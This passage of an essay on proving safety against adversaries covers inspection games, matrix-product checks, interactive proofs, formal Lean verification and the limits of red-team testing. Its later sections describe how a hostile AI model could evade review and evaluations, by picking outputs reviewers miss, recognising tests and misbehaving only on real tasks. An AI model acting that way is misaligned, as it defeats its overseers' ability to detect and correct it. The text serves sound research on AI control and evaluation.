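Weekly testing also produces more false alarms. At 5% per test, an honest plant would average between two and three a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, inspectors would have to allow only about 0.1% per test. If the weekly errors are independent, this raises Rokkasho's weekly threshold from 4.7 to 6.8 kg, still below a significant quantity. But the errors are not fully independent, because a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every week. Hakkila and colleagues concluded that gradual losses remained a problem in parts of the plant. Lyman doubts how well frequent balances work in practice because of Thorp's experience.

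### A small inspection game

Inspectors also have to decide when to visit. If they publish a timetable, a dishonest operator can break the rules whenever no visit is due. Suppose instead that a separate random draw each month gives a one in four chance of a visit, and that a visit always exposes a violation in the same month. Any violation then has a 25% chance of being discovered, whichever month the operator chooses and however well they know the system. An operator who breaks the rules in five different months has a 76% chance of being caught at least once.

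This method averages three visits a year, but some years will need more. An inspector with a fixed number of visits has a harder problem, because the operator can count them and will know when none are left. Take the smallest case, with two months and one visit. A successful violation is worth 1 to the operator, being caught costs 1, and obeying the rules is worth 0. The operator's results are:

| | Operator violates in month 1 | Operator waits for month 2 |
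|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in month 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector saves the visit for month 2 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom right value is 0 because an operator who sees no visit in month 1 knows one is coming in month 2 and so obeys the rules.

If the inspector always visits in the same month and the operator knows which, the operator gains 1. If the inspector instead visits in month 1 with a probability of one third, an operator who violates in month 1 gets −1 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1/3. An operator who waits gets 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 1/3. Either way, the random visit cuts the operator's expected gain by two thirds. It doesn't guarantee a chance of catching violations, because an operator who waits either violates undetected or doesn't violate at all.

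von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the problem for n periods, m visits and any number of planned violations. If a penalty is b times as large as the gain from a successful violation, the inspector should visit in the next period with the probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) · bᵐ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to m, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. In the small game, s(1, 0) is 1 and s(2, 1) is b + 2, which gives 1/3 when b is 1. With twelve months, three visits and one planned violation, the operator's expected gain is 0.55 if b is 1 and only 0.08 if b is 8.

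The formula for p doesn't depend on how many violations the operator plans or what each is worth. The only thing the inspector needs to know about what the operator wants is the ratio b, which depends on how much the operator minds being caught, and the monthly draw doesn't require even b. Von Stengel also shows that an inspector gains by committing to the random schedule in advance, because the operator then does best to obey the rules as long as any visits remain.

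These results assume that a visit at the right time always exposes a violation. If a visit reveals an 8 kg loss only 82% of the time, as with the monthly balances in South Carolina, the 25% chance of discovery falls to about 20%. A random schedule can stop the operator from choosing a safe month, but it does not reduce measurement error.

Random visits also protect only the sites inspectors know about. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on sites governments had declared, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. In 1997 the agency introduced an agreement that gives it wider access to look for undeclared activities, and Baker knows of no major failure where this stronger system applies.

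If the agency concludes that a country has no secret sites, it may relax its accounting at the declared ones, on the reasoning that turning stolen material into a weapon would require a secret plant. Kuperman and colleagues object that this works only if the agency finds every secret plant and nobody sends the material to another country for processing.

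## Where do proofs against an arbitrary adversary already exist, and how far do they reach?

Nuclear inspectors can rely on the conservation of plutonium, but measurement error can still hide some cheating. Computer scientists can often avoid this error because computers can store whole numbers exactly. Since the 1970s, they have designed checks for answers from untrusted sources, and for some of these checks they have proved that a cheat has only a small chance of passing.

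### Checking a matrix product

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the simplest such proofs in 1977, for a method that checks the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, a computer pairs every row of A with every column of B, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this ordinary method takes a billion multiplications.

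Suppose that you send A and B to somebody else's computer, and it returns a matrix C that is supposed to be the product AB. Freivalds' check has four steps:

1. Wait until C is fixed.
2. Toss a coin for each column of C and write down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Call this list of numbers r.
3. Calculate Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
4. Accept C if A(Br) and Cr are equal, and reject it if they differ.

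A correct C always passes, because (AB)r equals A(Br). Multiplying a matrix by a list is much less work than multiplying two matrices, so one round of the check takes about three million multiplications.

For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A cheat returns 51 instead of 50. There are four equally likely results of the coin tosses:

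| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

The wrong answer passes half the time. No wrong answer can do better, and the proof is short. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero. Call this entry d, and suppose that it is in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the one in position i, which is

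(Dr)ᵢ = d · rⱼ + s,

where s depends only on the other coin tosses. Imagine making all the other tosses first, so that s is settled. If the last coin gives rⱼ = 0, the entry is s, and if it gives rⱼ = 1, the entry is s + d. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them can be zero. At least one side of the last coin therefore exposes the error, and C passes with a probability of at most 1/2.

The probability that a wrong answer passes 20 rounds, with fresh coin tosses in each, is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to redo the whole calculation.

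This is a worst-case claim, since the limit holds for every wrong matrix a cheat could return. It is also constraint-like, because the proof never lists the possible errors. Recalculating a few randomly chosen entries would be a much weaker check. It would soon expose a faulty computer that got a tenth of the entries wrong, but if a cheat changed one entry in a million, each recalculated entry would have only a one in a million chance of finding it.

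The order of the steps matters because a cheat must not be able to predict the tosses when choosing C. A cheat who knew that they would come out as (1, 1) could return the rows (20, 21) and (43, 50). The errors of +1 and −1 in the first row would cancel in Cr, so the answer would pass. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. If the computers round their results, even an honestly computed C may not match exactly, so the checker has to allow a small difference, and a cheat can hide small errors within it.

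### Soundness

Freivalds' check is a simple case of what computer scientists call an interactive proof, an idea they developed in the 1980s. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has limited computing power but can toss coins and ask questions, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. A good procedure has two properties:

- Completeness means that if the statement is true, a prover who follows the procedure can get it accepted, at least with high probability.
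- Soundness means that if the statement is false, no prover, whatever its strategy, can get it accepted except with a small stated probability.

In symbols, soundness says that for every false statement x and every prover P,

Pr[the verifier accepts x from P] ≤ s,

where s is the stated probability. The formula has the same form as the worst-case claim about an AI model, with provers in place of policies.

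A verifier can even check a claim about something they cannot see. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is again under one in a million. The proof fails if the verifier has overlooked another source of information, such as a scratch on one ball, because the friend could then tell the balls apart even if they were the same colour.

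In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that an interactive proof exists for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long. The verifier still needs a precise statement to check, such as "this matrix is the product of those two" rather than "this is good medical advice."

### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum applied interactive proofs to AI models. Developers usually measure a model's accuracy as an average over many questions, but a model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong about the one a user cares about. A self-proving model answers a question and then has to prove to a fixed verifier that its answer is correct.

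One of their examples is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. Asked about 1,071 and 462, a self-proving model answers 21 and adds the numbers −3 and 7 as a proof. The verifier checks that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, and that

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left side of this equation, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger than 21. If a hostile model answers 7, which also divides both numbers, it has to find two whole numbers that make the left side equal to 7. This is impossible because the left side is always a multiple of 21.

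Training affects how often such a model produces a correct answer with a valid proof, so completeness is an average over the questions people are likely to ask. Soundness comes from the verifier, which rejects wrong answers to any question from any model, including one trained to deceive. A bad model therefore leaves its users with fewer accepted answers.

Losing answers can be serious if users need them urgently. A hostile model also keeps some freedom when more than one answer is acceptable. If a delivery company asks for any route under 100 km, the verifier can check the length, but the model can still choose a route that suits its own purpose. To prevent this, the company would have to include everything it cares about in the question.

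### Agreement among traitors

A different kind of proof covers groups of computers, some of which may be malicious. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem using Byzantine generals who are besieging a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the other generals. The loyal generals must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. A traitor can send any message to anyone.

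With three generals, one traitor is enough to make agreement impossible. Suppose one general receives an order from the commander to attack, but the other general reports being ordered to retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or the other general is lying, and the first general can't tell which because he receives the same messages in both cases.

With four generals, a simple procedure copes with one traitor. The three generals under the commander tell each other what order they received, and each follows the majority of the three orders they have now heard. If one of the three is the traitor, each loyal general has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the other three are all loyal and have heard the same three orders, so they all reach the same majority. In general, n computers can tolerate f traitors only if

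n ≥ 3f + 1,

unless they can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge.

Ten computers can therefore tolerate three traitors, whatever the three do, but the guarantee doesn't cover a fourth. Somebody has to justify by other means the assumption that there are at most three. That assumption may be reasonable for ten machines that break down for unrelated reasons. It is much less reasonable for ten copies of one AI model, because they all had the same training, so if one would betray its users, the others probably would too.

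### A proof from an untrusted source

The most impressive recent example of checking an untrusted answer involves a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero of this function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

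The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a finished Lean proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

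In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the tools which prepare a proof for the kernel are untrusted by design. Someone submitting a malicious proof could bypass them, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs without their help. The kernel is a verifier, and whoever or whatever wrote the proof is an untrusted prover. The check is the same whether the proof came from a careful mathematician, a careless one or a deceptive AI model.

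A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines without errors, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the result. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes on a large computer, and another, con-leche, took a little over three.

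Mathematicians could be sure that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true while they were still working out why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers that had grown to 265 pages two days after the announcement. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements in classical terms but does not fully prove any of them.

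### What still has to be trusted

The trusted base of a guarantee consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the Riemann hypothesis, it includes the checker, its axioms and the wording of the theorem, but no longer includes Alpöge or Claude.

A program that checks proofs can have bugs that let it accept a false proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI, and Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof exploited the kernel's failure to check certain expressions. Kiran Gopinathan then used the same bug to prove "False", from which anyone can derive any statement. Lean's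 developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

A week-old version of nanoda, the independent checker, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. The disproof contained an expression that this version wrongly accepted, in a place that the kernel didn't check. Two checkers with unrelated bugs are unlikely to accept the same accidental error, but an adversary can search for a proof that both accept.

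Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) was pessimistic about second checkers and could cite no case in which one had caught a false proof that the first had accepted. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them.

Lean's developers have also proved a checker correct. Breitner created con-leche because AI had become so good at finding bugs in the existing checkers (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Con-leche comes with a proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the program and this proof under Breitner's close supervision. An AI model therefore helped to write a checker that later accepted an AI model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Independent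 checking reduces the circularity, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and the kernel and other checkers that Claude did not write also accepted the proof of the hypothesis.

The proof about con-leche still assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains no contradiction. It also covers only con-leche's source code, so users must trust the compiler, the program that turns that code into processor instructions. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. This helps because Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share the same bug.

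Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements it does not prove. If a prover could add axioms freely, it could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and prove it in one line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and Sutherland found only Lean's three standard ones, including the axiom of choice, which mathematicians commonly use. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so nobody can prove from these axioms alone that they are free of contradiction.

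A valid proof is useless if the theorem is worded wrongly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No valid proof could exist, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because a prover can then succeed without proving the intended theorem.

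The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case because its formal statement is two lines long and was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement the year before anybody had a proof, so the wording didn't come from the prover. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

Other theorems are harder to check. When the company Axiom Math produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena had not yet met anyone who had checked those definitions carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its theorems, and in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper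 "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

A proof file can also be dangerous, because compiling it can run other code, which might delete files. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean, he first put them in an isolated environment for this reason. For the Riemann hypothesis, the final checks used an exported copy of the proof that could not run anything. A sound checker only protects people from accepting a false theorem, so they need separate protection from any harmful code that comes with the proof.

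### From theorems to programs

A program's behaviour is precise enough to prove things about if engineers state what the program should do. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs had previously taken experts years.

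The libraries belong to a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzz testing, or feeding a program enormous numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the small test programs that pass these inputs to a library. They show that each test program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on any input under 64 megabytes, including any that an attacker might design. Nobody could test all of these inputs, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

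These are worst-case claims about real software, but their scope is narrow. The proofs rule out crashes but not wrong answers, so a calculator that always printed 0 would meet the same standard. The library could still crash if used in ways that the test programs don't cover. The proofs also describe a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a family of processors, and a real machine may differ from the model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for one program on x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more common. Both projects worked with compiled code, so their proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct.

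In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. If they are right, the number of verified libraries could grow quickly without bringing us much closer to proving that a piece of software does what its users need.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Could a proof cover what an AI system does in the physical world? Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods for this. Each needs three parts:

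- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or sets a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose, for example, an AI model chooses the movements of an industrial robot arm. The specification requires that the arm never be moving when a person is within half a metre. The world model assumes that people approach at no more than 2 metres per second, that the arm moves at no more than 1 metre per second, and that its brakes stop it within half a second. A separate controller brakes the arm whenever a sensor detects a person within 2 metres, and keeps it still until the person has moved away.

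While the arm is braking, the distance between it and the person can shrink by at most (2 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.5 metres. At least half a metre is left when the arm stops, so the system meets the specification. The proof doesn't depend on the AI model's goals, because the controller can override it. It also doesn't require predicting where the person will go, because the world model allows any movement at up to 2 metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for people because their behaviour is too complicated to predict accurately.

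But if someone runs at 4 metres per second, the distance can shrink by 2.5 metres and the arm can hit them. The proof is still valid, but it relied on a world model that was wrong. The engineers could allow for runners by braking at 3 metres instead of 2, but the arm would stand still for more of the day.

Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for systems that deal with the economy or with people in general, and expect that AI will have to help build those models. The specification also gets harder to write, because harm can't be measured as easily as a distance of half a metre. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would need a formal definition of harm and a very detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice.

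The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a guardrail that relies on estimated probabilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world rather than act in it. It would assess each action that an AI agent proposes and block those that are too risky. Suppose that it gives a 90% probability to a theory under which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and a 10% probability to a theory under which the chance is 20%. The overall risk is

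0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209,

or about 2%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action, although the likelier theory says it is safe.

Like any trusted model, this guardrail needs a separate justification. Its estimates must be accurate for the actions the agent proposes, and a hostile agent would look for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and his colleagues say more research is needed on whether the guardrail could guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. They expect stronger guarantees to require limits on how developers design the agent, which would mean no longer treating it as a black box.

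### Is the world too complicated?

An obvious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

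(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is a fair reply, but the guarantee may be weak. If ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Keeping it at 99.9% over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in a million. A hostile model also makes ε harder to estimate, because it can steer towards situations where the world model is wrong, even if these make up only one in a million ordinary situations.

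Their second reply is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans. That requires sufficiently accurate models of the world to be possible, so chaos does not make the world completely unpredictable. But an attacker and a defender need different models. A burglar needs to know about one weak window, while the homeowner needs to know about every way in. The AI system's own knowledge might not help the defender either, since it may be unreadable or come from a source nobody trusts.

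Finally, they argue that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it makes a world model worth having, though its assumptions may still be false. The worker who ran at the robot arm broke a written assumption, so engineers could find the number and change it. If the engineers had only tested the arm with people who walked, they would have relied on the same assumption, perhaps without noticing.

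A formal specification may not match the mathematics it is meant to express. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) studies how AI translates mathematical texts into Lean, and proves that resolving the ambiguities in such texts is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The paper also identifies real mistranslations, including one in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the written paper. Lean's check still establishes the formal theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

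Precise mathematical prose can lose its meaning in translation, and an instruction such as "don't harm anyone" is likely to lose more. But the result of Bastounis and colleagues is about a method that would work for every text, and people can still translate a particular sentence correctly. They did so for the Riemann hypothesis, which is two lines long and which number theorists had studied for more than 150 years. No definition of harm has withstood nearly as much study.

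### What proof can do for an untrusted model

The 123 verified libraries may not be a sign that developers will soon be able to prove that their most advanced models are safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* expresses low confidence in current worst-case assurances, which suggests that such proofs are still far off. But it dates from July 2026, three months before the libraries, so it does not cover them.

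The libraries would probably not have changed that judgement much. They show that AI can produce proofs on a scale that is impractical for human experts, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that even 17 million lines are manageable. For an advanced AI model, the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to state the theorem. Running a model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so a customer could use a version of Freivalds' check to verify that a cloud company had done the arithmetic correctly. This would confirm that the output came from the model, but it would not protect the customer if the model were hostile.

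Proof is more promising for the safeguards around a model. The network device that passes on at most 10 gigabytes a day and the payment system that caps spending both run ordinary software with a precise job. Engineers could try to prove that these programs enforce their limits for every possible sequence of requests. Such a proof would rule out programming mistakes in the network device as a way past its limit, but it would not rule out a second network cable.

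Most safety protocols also have parts that a proof cannot reach. Consider again the protocol that selects outputs at random for human review, but now suppose that reviewers miss a harmful output with probability m. The first harmful output gets through if nobody reviews it, or if somebody reviews it and misses the harm. With a review probability of q, the chance of this is

(1 − q) + qm.

If the software selects 99% of outputs for review (q) and reviewers miss 5% of the bad ones they see (m), a bad output gets through about 6% of the time. Engineers might prove that the software selects 99% of outputs and that no model can predict which ones, but the proof would cover only one of those six percentage points. The other five depend on m, for which there is no proven bound. m also isn't fixed, because a hostile model would choose the outputs that reviewers are most likely to miss. The only way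 to estimate it is to have someone try to fool the reviewers.

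## What does it show when a red team fails to break a safeguard?

Suppose a red team wants to measure m, the rate at which reviewers miss harmful outputs. It invents 20 ways to disguise harmful code and sends the reviewers 100 examples of each. The best disguise gets past them five times. A hostile model could copy that disguise, so the red team knows such a model could fool the reviewers about 5% of the time, but it doesn't know how well a disguise it hasn't tried would work.

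### A lower bound on the worst case

A worst-case claim covers every policy in the set Π, but a red team can try only some of them. If T stands for the policies it tries, then

highest risk in T ≤ highest risk in Π.

The red team measures the left side, but the developer needs the right side to be below the limit ε. A measurement above ε shows that the claim is false, but the claim may still be false if the measurement is below ε, because a policy nobody tried could exceed the limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model can do.

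Conservation arguments give upper bounds. Suppose an engineer tests 50 wind turbines in the open and the best one captures 48% of the wind's power. This shows that turbines can reach at least 48%. Testing more turbines might raise that figure, but it would never prove that the ceiling is 59.3%, which Betz derived from the balance equations.

The gap between what testers find and what is possible can be large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The 5% was a correct lower bound on what the model could do, but treating it as an upper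 bound would have been wrong by a factor of 20.

Testers can miss a problem even when nobody is hiding it. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly did not detect that a version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour.

### The rule of three

If failures are accidents, running more tests helps, and statisticians can calculate how much. Suppose that every test has the same probability p of revealing a failure, and that the tests are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper limit on p, we look for the value that would make such a clean result a one in twenty event:

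(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, because a higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty. Drug regulators rely on the same rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in the trial.

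A 1% limit on the failure rate may be fine for spelling mistakes, but a model that handles a million requests could still fail 10,000 times. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need three million tests without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

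We can also ask how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses: that a model's failure rate is p, and that it is only half as high. After n clean tests, the odds in favour of the higher rate shrink by the factor

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The table applies this to 520 clean tests, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench, for someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely:

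| Higher failure rate | Probability of the higher rate after 520 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% |

When a red team fails to break a safeguard, that is strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are large enough to test for some common harms but about a thousand times too small for rare ones.

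Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from a small test set. They measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, even if it usually produced a harmless one. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate. Using 900 queries, they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test queries are typical of the real ones, and the misuse forecasts also assume that the people sending harmful queries don't adapt, but an intelligent opponent would violate both assumptions.

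### A policy that chooses its moment

Consider a policy that misbehaves on one input in a million and behaves perfectly on the rest. The probability that it passes 300 randomly chosen tests is

(1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9997,

or 99.97%. The rule of three is still correct here, since one in a million is less than 1%. But it limits only how often the policy misbehaves, and the damage also depends on when. A careless model makes mistakes on important and unimportant tasks alike. A hostile model could behave well for months and then act on the one task where it can do the most harm.

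A policy that recognises tests is even harder to catch. Suppose that a model does harm in a fraction h of the tasks it believes are real, and never in a task it believes is a test. Suppose also that it mistakes a test for a real task with probability f. Each test then exposes it with probability f × h, so 300 clean, independent tests limit only the product:

f × h ≤ 1%, and therefore h ≤ 1%/f.

If the model mistakes half of the tests for real tasks, h is at most 2%. If it mistakes only one test in twenty, h could be as high as 20%. If it never mistakes a test for a real task, f is zero, and no number of clean tests would put a limit on h.

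*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

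These models still made many mistakes, so f was not zero. But a hostile model could make f very small without classifying every task correctly, by acting only when it was almost certain that a task was real. It would miss some opportunities as a result.

Testers often look for signs in a model's writing that it recognises a test, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. The evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of other models. Researchers have also trained a model to add type hints, a harmless kind of label,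 to its Python code during tests but not in real use. A model can therefore behave differently when tested, whether or not ordinary training produces such a model.

A control evaluation avoids part of this problem because the red team chooses the hostile policy, so the suspect model's good behavior can't mask a weak safeguard. The red team can also attack in every trial instead of waiting for a one-in-a-million input. The rule of three is then useful again. If 300 independent attempts with the same strategy all fail, we can be 95% confident that this strategy works less than 1% of the time, though that limit doesn't apply to strategies the red team didn't use.

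### Tested and certified image classifiers

Researchers have closed part of the gap between tests and guarantees for image classifiers, programs that give a picture a label such as "cat". An attacker can often change the label by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. Testing a defence shows only that it resisted the attacks somebody tried, and defences that passed their developers' tests have often failed against later attackers. A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration within a stated set can change the label.

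Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a certified defence that works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel of each copy.
2. Let the original classifier, called the base classifier, label each noisy copy.
3. Answer with the most common label.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The size of an attacker's change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the scale each.

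Suppose there are only two labels, and the base classifier calls a noisy copy "cat" with a probability p of more than 1/2. The most common label then remains "cat" for every change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. R is called the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. Think of the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the original picture. An attacker who changes the picture by an amount r moves the whole cloud by r, but the old and new clouds still overlap. Of all the base classifiers that label 90% of the old cloud "cat", the worst is one that separates the two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For this classifier, the probability of "cat" in the new cloud is

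Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(x) is the area under the bell curve to the left of x. A change of 0.5 lowers the probability from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to exactly 50%. For any smaller change, even the worst base classifier still labels most of the copies "cat".

This is a worst-case claim about a black box, since the theorem holds however the base classifier works. It also works like a constraint, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented. The attacker can choose the change but not the noise, just as it could not choose the coin tosses in Freivalds' check. The noise also makes it harder for the base classifier to recognise a test. Because the two clouds overlap, the classifier cannot reliably tell which one a copy came from, and this limits how differently it can treat them. The argument would fail if the classifier had another clue, such as the date.

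Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by labelling 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. They allowed a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius was too large. Sampling gives a worst-case limit here because the theorem connects the average over random copies to every small change to the picture. A red team that has tried 300 attacks has no such theorem to connect those attacks to the ones it didn't try.

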